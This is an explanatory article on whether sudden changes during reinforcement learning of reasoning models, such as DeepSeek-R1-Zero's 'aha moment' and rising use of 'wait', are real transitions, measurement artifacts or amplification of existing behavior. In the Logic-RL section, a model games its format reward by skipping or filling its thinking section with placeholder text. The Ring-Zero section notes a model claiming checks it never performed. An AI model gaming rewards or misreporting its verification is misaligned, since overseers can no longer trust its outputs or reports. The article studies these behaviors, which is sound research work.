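# Abrupt behavioral changes during reinforcement learning of reasoning models

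## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement, and what a sudden change could mean

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Since 2024, developers have trained them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Several teams have reported abrupt changes in behavior during this training. Responses grow longer, words of self-correction appear, the success rate jumps after a long flat stretch, or training collapses. Researchers disagree about what these changes are. A sudden change may reflect a real shift in how the model solves problems, it may result from how researchers measured it or set up the run, or training may have made common a behavior the model already showed occasionally.

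### Base models, rollouts and verifiable rewards

Training starts from a base model, a network that has been trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text but not yet to follow instructions. Many developers end this pretraining with a mid-training stage on selected data rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. A chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. A rollout is one complete response from the model during training, including both the reasoning and the answer.

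A verifiable reward is a score that a fixed program can compute from the rollout. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, a math answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program uses test cases instead of a reference answer. The program does not check whether the reasoning was sound.

In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues gave the method its name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), in *Tülu 3*. They took the standard recipe for training on human preferences, in which a second network imitates human ratings, and replaced that network with an answer checker. They described the result as a simpler form of earlier work on bootstrapped reasoning and on feedback from running code. Their roughly 30,000 training prompts covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions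 with checkable constraints. RLVR came last in their pipeline, after two other rounds of fine-tuning, and its effects were small. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the method's rise to a central role to 2024–2026, with OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. The best-known report of a sudden change concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RLVR directly to a base model, an approach called "zero-RL".

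### One training step

In each training step, the current model writes a group of rollouts for every problem in a batch. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 512 responses per update. The checker assigns each rollout a reward, and an algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than expected. The update shifts the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts, so the training data change along with the model.

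"Better than expected" needs a yardstick. Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a separate value model to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, judges each response only against its peers from the same prompt. (In that first version the scores still came from a learned reward model; the pairing with a plain checker followed later.) For a rollout with reward r, the advantage is

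A = (r − mean) / std,

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 2 of 8 rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, the success would get +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect on the update. A reward of 10 instead of 1 for a correct answer produces the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

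GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so a digression gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If the word "wait" appears more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, training tends to make it more frequent, whether or not it helped solve the problem.

When all 8 rollouts fail, or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Such a group is called a zero-advantage group, and its rewards contribute nothing to the GRPO update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the number of all-correct groups keeps growing during a run, leaving fewer useful problems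 in each batch. The system therefore discards groups with 0 or 100 percent success and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) instead steers sampling toward problems with a success rate near 50 percent, where the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is highest.

Any explanation of sudden change needs to consider zero-advantage groups. A problem that the model never solves has no effect on the weights until a rollout happens to succeed, and then it has a strong effect. A flat reward curve can therefore mean that the model is receiving no signal from such problems. How long this lasts depends on how rarely rollouts succeed.

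The training objective discourages large changes to the model. DeepSeek's software generates 8,192 rollouts at a time and trains on them in 16 portions, so from the second portion onward the model being trained differs from the one that generated the text. GRPO accounts for this with an objective taken from PPO, which divides the probability that the current model gives a token by the probability that the sampling model gave it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The objective stops increasing once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a token with a negative advantage. A KL penalty also discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model, though some recipes, including *DAPO*, omit it.

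With the common setting ε = 0.2, the clip lets a token with probability 0.01 rise to 0.012 before the next round of sampling. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the clip doesn't restrict its rise. *DAPO* concludes that the clip mainly holds back unlikely tokens, and raises ε for the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement stage of DeepSeek-R1, but warned that a high value can make training unstable. Developers' choice of ε therefore partly determines how fast a rare behavior can spread.

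### What the curves measure

Most charts of RLVR show pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, which evaluators estimate by averaging over several samples per problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The two can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that their model Codex solved 28.8 percent of programming problems in a test set with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

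Their estimator for pass@k draws n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the group above, with n = 8 and c = 2, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. For RLVR the comparison of the two measures is informative because pass@1 can climb while pass@k at large k stays where it was. The model then finds more reliably what it could already find with enough tries.

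Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of all possible next tokens, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token is certain, and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when two tokens are equally likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth exceeded 0.672. The uncertain positions tended to hold connecting words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", while the near-certain ones completed words, formulas or code. They call the uncertain ones forking tokens because the reasoning can branch there. "Wait", the usual marker of reflection, therefore appears where several next tokens are plausible, and a modest shift in their probabilities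 can change what the model writes next.

### Steep curves and discontinuities

Four changes have attracted the word "sudden". The first is growth in the average length of responses. Reflection is another: markers such as "wait" or "recheck" appear, which observers take as a sign that the model is reconsidering. A reward jump is a fast rise in success after a plateau, often near zero; the name "grokking-like" for it comes from supervised learning, where some networks generalize long after they have fit their training data. Collapse is a fast, large and often lasting loss of reward. (The "entropy collapse" in *DAPO* is something else, a rapid fall in token entropy that leaves the rollouts in a group nearly identical.)

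None of these requires a discontinuity. Each update moves the weights a little, and the model's probabilities vary continuously with the weights. Compounding can still make the change look abrupt. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20 percent with each round of sampling, it passes 0.5 after 22 rounds, which is about 3 percent of the horizontal axis on a chart of 650 rounds. All-or-nothing scoring makes the change look even more abrupt, because the reward can rise much faster than the accuracy of each step. If a problem has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the model solves it about 1 percent of the time at 80 percent accuracy per step, about 12 percent at 90 percent, about 36 percent at 95 percent, and about 82 percent at 99 percent.

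### Three readings and their tests

A steep curve could reflect a transition (the model starts solving problems in a new way), an artifact (the metric or the set-up produces the jump) or amplification (training makes the model more often do something it already did). These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Reading | Behavior at step 0 | Under another metric or setting | In repeated runs |
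|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | Absent, even in many samples | The jump remains | The jump recurs, perhaps at a different step |
| Artifact | Present or absent | The jump shrinks, vanishes or moves with the setting | The jump recurs only with the same metric or setting |
| Amplification | Present but rare | The increase remains, often as a smooth rise | The increase recurs from the same base model and varies between base models |

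Checking step 0 means sampling the base model before any reinforcement. A behavior that doesn't appear in 16 responses may well appear in 1,000, so its absence is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. Another approach is to compare the model before and after training. Wang and colleagues followed RLVR on the Qwen3-14B base model for 1,360 steps and found that the base and final models still shared more than 86 percent of their high-entropy positions when both processed the final model's responses. That fits amplification, although two models can favor different continuations at the same high-entropy positions.

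The test of whether a jump persists under a different metric comes from a debate about pretraining. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are missing in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from metrics that give credit only for a fully correct output, and that the curves become smooth under continuous measures. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the matter as contested. Some jumps do appear under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability of the correct choice and by a squared-error measure, and performance still rose sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language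 Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics. Neither result concerns RLVR, so the same test can be applied there, but the pretraining findings can't be assumed to hold.

In RLVR, the all-or-nothing score is the training signal, whereas in the pretraining debate it was a measure that researchers applied afterwards. When a problem goes from no successes to a few, its group stops being a zero-advantage group and begins to change the weights, so a threshold in the reward can cause a real change in learning. A smoother metric may show that the underlying skill was rising all along, but the change in learning would still be real.

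A sudden change may come from the training settings as well as from the choice of metric. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score and response length both jump at step 8,200, where its developers doubled the maximum response length, and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump to that decision.

A jump that appears in one training run but not in the next may still be real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and tested them on longer sums. The results fell into separate clusters, both under exact match and under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token. Telling whether a jump is real therefore takes multiple runs.

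The readings do not always exclude one another. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the emergence of reasoning under RLVR as a phase transition that comes from sharper probabilities on elementary steps. Models were trained only on the elementary skills and tested on unseen problems that combine several. On this account, amplifying individual steps produces a transition in the ability to solve whole problems. But the study defines emergence by a threshold on solvability, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to it too. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead explain jumps by how difficulty is distributed across the training problems. In their theory, progress is steady when difficulty rises gradually from problem to problem, and long plateaus with abrupt transitions appear when the range of difficulty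 has gaps.

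## Reports from large training runs

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with the release, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to recognize and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

OpenAI supported this with benchmark scores and a few sample chains of thought. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74 percent with one sample per problem, against 12 percent for the earlier model GPT-4o. A chart plots o1's AIME accuracy against training compute. OpenAI describes the improvement as smooth, and nothing in the announcement suggests a sudden change. But accuracy can rise smoothly while the wording of the reasoning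 changes abruptly, so the chart doesn't show when self-correction appeared. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage among other reasons, and showed summaries written by the model instead, so outsiders could not count how often o1 corrected itself.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek published far more about its run. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. The run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. The prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy because they wanted to see what the model would develop without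 one.

Over the run, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or from about 5 to about 23 of the exam's 30 problems. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, describes the increase as steady and consistent.

DeepSeek also broke down accuracy by difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems labeled from level 1 to level 5. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy soon reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. It rose from about 78 to 95 percent on level 4 and from about 55 to 90 percent on level 5, so the later gains came mostly from hard problems. These averages show no long plateau near zero followed by a jump, although accuracy on individual problems could still have jumped.

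### The "aha moment" and the word counts

The best-known evidence from the run is a single response. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the passage as an example of the model learning to rethink. In the paper's first version, the developers called it an aha moment for themselves as well.

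The excerpt is weak evidence of a change in method. The second attempt begins with the same squaring step as the first, and the printed text breaks off before an answer, so readers can't tell whether trying again helped. DeepSeek gives no step number for the checkpoint. The passage may also be atypical, because it uses "I", while DeepSeek notes elsewhere that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. The excerpt doesn't show that the behavior was new, either. Researchers later found self-reflection in samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces during pretraining.

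DeepSeek counted how often the model used ten reflective words, compiled from three experts' suggestions: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count rose gradually to between 5 and 7 times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

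The paper uses both "count" and "frequency" for the ten-word count and gives no rate per token, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek adjusted for response length. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during the run, which would have raised the raw count of almost any common word, and the list includes "but" and "however". For example, if responses became ten times as long while the count per response grew sixfold, the words would have become 40 percent rarer per 1,000 tokens. Length alone explains the spikes in "wait" less convincingly, because a word that is nearly absent stays rare when responses double or triple in length.

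A count per 1,000 tokens avoids this problem. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used one to track "wait" through the training of openly released models. In 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that almost never used the word, accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of them. But the base model of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, already used "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens. Zero-RL raised that rate to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, and it ended at 12.4.

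Zero-RL can therefore make the word more frequent even after adjusting for length, at least in a model that already used it. Kou and colleagues also found one exception to the pattern, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose use of the word rose from almost none to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens. Neither result establishes what happened in R1-Zero. DeepSeek released the starting and final weights, so researchers can compare the model before and after training, but dating the spikes would require the intermediate checkpoints.

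### The length cap at step 8,200

The spikes in "wait" came at about the same time as the maximum response length was raised from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump in performance and response length to this increase.

| Training step | Maximum response length | What DeepSeek reports |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 32,768 tokens | AIME at 15.6 percent; "wait" nearly absent |
| 4,000–7,000 | 32,768 tokens | Occasional use of "wait" |
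| After 8,000 | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 | Spikes in "wait" |
| 8,200 | Doubled to 65,536 tokens | Jump in performance and response length |
| 10,400 | 65,536 tokens | End of the run; AIME at 77.9 percent |

The January 2025 version did not mention the new cap and described the growth in length as "not the result of external adjustments". The revised version lists the change among the training settings but still attributes longer thinking solely to "intrinsic adaptation". That explanation can be correct only for the steps before 8,200, when the cap was constant. Even in those steps, a loss formula that favors long responses may have contributed.

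*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. The team reduced anthropomorphic descriptions and clarified technical details in response to reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, welcomed the openness but thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models, Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

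The cap could have affected how often the model wrote "wait" through the reward. A response that hits the limit stops before its final answer, so it can't be marked correct. Under the old cap, a model that rechecked its work at length on a hard problem risked getting no reward, and training would have made such responses less likely. Doubling the cap allowed some of them to finish and receive a reward. If "wait" is common in very long responses, it would have become more common as they did. In that case the change in the model's writing would be real, but its timing would be due to the developers raising the cap.

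This explanation is an inference, because DeepSeek connects the new cap with performance and length but not with "wait". The timing is also too imprecise to confirm it. "After step 8,000" and "step 8,200" are round figures, only 2 percent of the run apart, and if the spikes began before the cap changed, something else must have started them. Another scheduled change did happen at step 8,000. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model used in the KL penalty with the latest version of the model, which let the model drift further from where it began. But the 19 earlier replacements were not followed by comparable spikes, so this is an unlikely cause on its own.

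Events before step 8,200 need another explanation. They include the occasional use of "wait" from step 4,000, the early part of the gradual rise in the ten-word count, and much of the improvement on AIME. The first version of the paper reports a final AIME score of 71.0 percent, and the revised version reports 77.9 percent. If the lower score comes from a checkpoint before the cap changed, the remaining steps added about 7 of the 62 points that the model gained on AIME.

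### A trillion-parameter run

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a larger base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. It scored 89.1 percent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 71.7 percent after 5,200 steps. The researchers report that the trillion-parameter model's reward and response length rose steadily over the first 2,800 steps.

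This run had more scheduled changes than DeepSeek's. Tang and colleagues began with a response window of about 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached about 64,000. They switched to harder training problems after step 2,800. They also chose a loss formula that favors long responses, because base models tend to answer briefly. Since they were partly aiming for longer responses, the growth in length is weak evidence that the model learned the value of longer reasoning by itself.

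One of their side experiments is relevant to the R1-Zero cap. They trained the 104-billion-parameter model with windows of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the larger window made responses nearly twice as long but improved the reward only marginally. Responses to easy questions, which the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, also kept getting longer during training. In DeepSeek's run, by contrast, performance jumped along with response length, possibly because the old cap had been cutting off solutions that would have succeeded with more room. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

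Tang and colleagues list self-verification among five behaviors that they say emerged spontaneously. Their one example is a response about the volume of liquid in a partly filled cylindrical tank. After reaching an answer, the model compares it with the standard formula, then writes "Wait" and rechecks an integral. Both checks confirm the answer, which is correct, so the example doesn't show the model catching an error. The response also mentions "looking up similar problems", but the paper describes no search tool, so at least some of the language of checking doesn't correspond to an actual check.

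The researchers don't report how often self-verification occurred or at which training step it appeared, and they give no comparable sample from the base model. They do report that the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward before it would format its steps and verify its work, while the larger model did not. This could be important evidence about the effect of scale, but without rates for the two models, readers can't judge how large the difference was.

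Their account of the first training stage fits amplification better than a transition. They say the base model rarely reasons step by step because it gives the necessary tokens very low probabilities, which the algorithm then raises. They trace the model's slangy asides, such as "brain fart", to forum discussions and other informal writing in the pretraining data. But they also argue for an early period of discovery, in which the model unlocked dormant reasoning patterns before learning to use them more reliably. Their evidence is that pass@1024 rose at first and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They widened the response window during the same stage, so some of the early rise may reflect the extra room to finish a solution.

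A model may write more checks after training while becoming less able to find a faulty step. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model's judgments of solutions when it saw only the final answer with its judgments when it saw the full chain of thought. During RLVR, judgments based on the final answer improved along with problem-solving ability, but judgments of the full reasoning could get worse.

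### What a single run can establish

The single R1-Zero run shows that zero-RL can take a strong base model to long responses and much higher accuracy. The order of events in its log also rules out some causes. For example, the new cap can't have produced the "wait"s that appeared thousands of steps earlier. But no parallel run kept the old cap, so we can't separate the effect of the new cap from that of continued training. We also can't tell from one run whether "wait" would spike again, or at the same point, with a different random seed.

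A control run would start from the checkpoint at step 8,200, keep the limit at 32,768 tokens and continue for the remaining 2,200 steps. Researchers could compare its rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens with the rate in the original run. Spikes only under the larger limit would be evidence that the limit caused them, while spikes in both runs would be evidence against this. Running several seeds for each setting would show how much the timing varies by chance.

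Cost is one obstacle. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours and estimated the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. If every step cost the same, one control branch would add about $43,000. A cheaper but weaker comparison may already exist, because DeepSeek also applied zero-RL to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. A late spike in "wait" in that run would show that the spike doesn't require a larger maximum length, though the absence of one could be due to the different base model. DeepSeek published word counts only for R1-Zero.

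## Small open replications

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero but not its training code or data, so outside researchers had to rebuild the method to watch a full training run. The first attempts appeared within days. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Their example script uses two GPUs. The team put the cost at under $30, according to The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*. On January 25, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) announced that long chains of thought and self-reflection can emerge in a 7-billion-parameter model after training on 8,000 math problems.

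### Models, tasks and costs

The model in that announcement was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. *SimpleRL*, a set of slides by Zeng, Huang and colleagues, reports that the model's average over five math benchmarks rose from 30.2 to 48.8 percent. The size of the gain depends on how one measures the starting point. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the base model scores 52.4 percent in the slides and 63.6 percent in the group's later paper, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025). Training adds about 25 points in the slides and 17 in the paper.

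Other groups varied the task, the algorithm and the starting model. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao et al., 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) trained four Qwen2.5 base models on up to 129,000 math and reasoning problems. *DAPO* and *SRPO* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) both started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham et al., 2025) applied a method called RLSP to an instruction-tuned Llama model from Meta. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) trained VisualThinker, a small model that answers questions about images.

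| Run | Starting model | Task and algorithm | Accuracy in percent | Response length | Reported behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues | Ten base models, 0.5B to 32B | Math; GRPO | Average up by 9 to 22 points | Rises in nine of ten | Differs between models |
| Logic-RL, Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Logic puzzles; REINFORCE++ | Puzzles: 19 to 89 | About 500 to 2,000 tokens | Reflection by step 10, no jump |
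| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 32B | Math and reasoning; PPO | AIME 2024 at the end: 17.9 (7B), 48.1 (32B) | Rises; fluctuates at 32B | Sudden "step moments" |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | Math; modified GRPO | AIME 2024: near 0 to 50 | Rises, with stagnation or decline in places | Reflection, almost absent at first |
| *SRPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | Math, then code; modified GRPO | AIME 2024 at the end: 50.0 | Rises on math, hardly on code | Gradual rise in reflection |
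| RLSP, Ye and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math; PPO | MATH-500: 50.6 to 73.4, mostly from fine-tuning | Grows only with a length bonus | Backtracking with the bonus |
| VisualThinker, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B base | Spatial questions; GRPO | CV-Bench: 31.4 to 59.5 | Falls, then rises | "Aha moment" |

Most of these runs used far less compute than R1-Zero, which took about 101,000 GPU-hours. For SimpleRL-Zoo, SourcePulse's *simpleRL-reason* lists 16 H100 GPUs for 15 hours (240 GPU-hours) per 100 steps with the 7B and 14B models, and 64 H100s for a day and a half (about 2,300 GPU-hours) with the 32B model. Zhou and colleagues used four H100s, and Ye and colleagues used 24 for most experiments.

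Step counts are a poor way to compare training between replications, because groups sample different numbers of responses per step. Several groups advertise that they matched DeepSeek's own experiment on Qwen2.5-32B in a fraction of the steps. For the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero model, Hu and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step for 1,200 steps, or about 9.8 million responses. If DeepSeek used 512 responses per step for its Qwen model, as it did for R1-Zero, then its roughly 10,000 steps took about 5 million. Open-Reasoner-Zero would then have needed about a tenth of the steps but nearly twice the responses. The number of responses per step also affects how sudden a change looks on a chart. Xie and colleagues sampled only 64 per step, so 1,800 of their steps cover about as many responses as 14 steps of Open-Reasoner-Zero.

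### Announced jumps and gradual curves

Zhou and colleagues claim the first successful replication of the "aha moment" in a model that handles images. Their evidence is one response, in which the model decides that a bed is not above a doorway and then writes "But wait! I can think of something else." The printed excerpt ends there. Their length curve is weak evidence of reflection. Responses first became shorter as training quickly suppressed the base model's tendency to write HTML code, then grew under a cap of 700 tokens.

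Some of the accuracy gain probably came from learning to give a readable answer. Before training, the model scored 0.16 percent on questions about the order of objects in depth, far below what guessing would score. The instruction-tuned version of the same model wrote only short, trivial reasoning after reinforcement learning, yet it scored 66.0 percent on CV-Bench, compared with 59.5 percent for the model with the "aha moment". *VisualThinker*, a later abstract from the same team, repeats the replication claim and reports 70.6 percent after adding a small amount of "cold-start" data, which are examples used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

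The DAPO paper goes further and claims that training produced modes of reasoning the model initially lacked. It prints two responses as evidence. In one, the model calculates that 54.75 people own all four items in a puzzle, states that the number must be whole, and tries another method. This reflection at least responds to a real contradiction. But the paper gives no counts of such passages, so readers can't tell how rare they were at the start of training or how many steps the increase took.

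The best-documented jump is in Open-Reasoner-Zero. Around step 680, the reward, the average response length and the average length of correct responses containing reflection words all began to rise faster. Hu and colleagues read outputs from before and after that step and found more pronounced reflection afterwards. They list no change in settings at step 680, so the training schedule is a less likely cause than in R1-Zero.

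Their measure of reflection is weak, though, because longer responses are more likely to contain words such as "wait". Hu and colleagues also report that their 7B model made step-like gains on benchmarks including AIME 2024. It ended at 17.9 percent on AIME 2024, or between 5 and 6 of the 30 problems, so one newly solved problem would make a visible step. They describe training reward and response length as growing steadily across all four model sizes. They call for further investigation of the jump and have released their code and data, so other groups can check whether it recurs.

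Researchers who plotted reflection words over time saw them become gradually more common. SRPO counted responses with expressions of rechecking, hesitation or exploring another approach, which became steadily more frequent from a low level. Longer responses alone would have raised this count, too.

Xie and colleagues tracked individual words over the first 1,800 steps of Logic-RL training to test whether an "aha moment" occurs. "Check" and "verify" slowly became more common, as did conversational phrases such as "Let's" and cautious words such as "yet". Chinese words began to appear in English responses. None of these changes was sudden. Response length also grew almost linearly over the first 1,000 steps. The model already showed self-reflection, exploration and verification at step 10, after 640 responses. They conclude that training "likely lacks a sudden 'aha moment'".

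Ten small updates are unlikely to have created these behaviors, so the starting model probably had them already, much as the earlier pilot study oat-zero had found in other models. This is consistent with amplification. But Xie and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, so their word counts don't show how reflection first arises in a base model. This is less of a concern because they compared the two kinds of starting model and found nearly identical curves for reward and validation accuracy. The reward also encouraged visible reasoning. Under early versions of the rules, the model skipped the thinking section or filled it with phrases like "thinking process here", so the researchers tightened the format check until such shortcuts no longer earned reward.

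### Length and verification in ten base models

Many replicators treat growth in response length as a sign of deeper reasoning. Zeng and colleagues tested this connection in SimpleRL-Zoo. Because responses stuck in repetition inflate the average length, they averaged only the responses that ended normally and separately measured the share that hit the length limit. They also used GPT-4o to label responses to olympiad problems for four behaviors: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases.

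The table shows eight of the ten models. "Easy" problems come from GSM8K and level 1 of MATH, "medium" from levels 1 to 4, and "hard" from levels 3 to 5. The simple prompt asks only for step-by-step thinking, while the chat prompt uses Qwen's chat format and asks for a boxed answer.

| Base model | Problems and prompt | Average accuracy in percent | Change in labeled behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
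| Mistral-7B | Easy, simple | 5.3 to 18.6 | Low throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy, simple | 10.6 to 22.0 | Enumeration and verification up 3 to 4 times |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy, chat | 11.3 to 29.2 | Enumeration and verification up 3 to 4 times |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard, chat | 27.6 to 49.6 | Verification and backtracking from near 0 to about 50 percent |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium, simple | 12.1 to 20.9 | Subgoal setting up 4 to 5 times |
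| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard, simple | 18.5 to 36.1 | Subgoal setting up 4 to 5 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard, chat | 40.3 to 55.2 | Little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard, chat | 45.9 to 61.9 | Little change |

All eight wrote longer responses after training, but what they added differed. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 steps, and its responses contained more checking. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already checked their work before training and wrote somewhat more afterward. Mistral-7B added gibberish in several languages, often until it hit the length limit. Its score on GSM8K still rose from 21.2 to 75.0 percent, so accuracy can improve a great deal without more verification. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model whose responses did not grow, gained 22 points on average.

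Mistral-Small-24B is the best candidate for a real transition, since it almost never verified or backtracked at first. Zeng and colleagues call the increase in these behaviors dramatic but don't name a step at which it happened. The low starting rate may also partly reflect the prompt. In one printed example, a base model answers a math question with stray chat markup and a list of multiples instead of a solution. A model confused by the format has little chance to show that it can check its work. Testing the base model under several prompts would show how much the prompt matters.

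The models in the table also received different problems and prompts, which complicates the comparison between families. Difficulty alone can change whether responses grow or shrink during training. Qwen2.5-7B's responses became shorter when Zeng and colleagues trained it on easy problems, but training Mistral-7B on hard ones made its responses much longer without any gain in accuracy. The choice of measure also matters, because in DeepSeek-Math-7B, reflection words stayed rare while the GPT-4o labels became more common, so a word count would have missed the change.

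### Starting points and length bonuses

Instruction tuning before reinforcement can suppress these changes. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward for correctness alone and saw neither longer responses nor any search behavior. They then gave correctness a weight of 0.8 and added a length term, −C/n, with a weight of 0.2, where n is the number of tokens in the response and C is a constant. Responses grew longer, and the model began to backtrack and verify. Ye and colleagues explain that a KL penalty applies at each token and so discourages long responses, and that the length term offsets this penalty.

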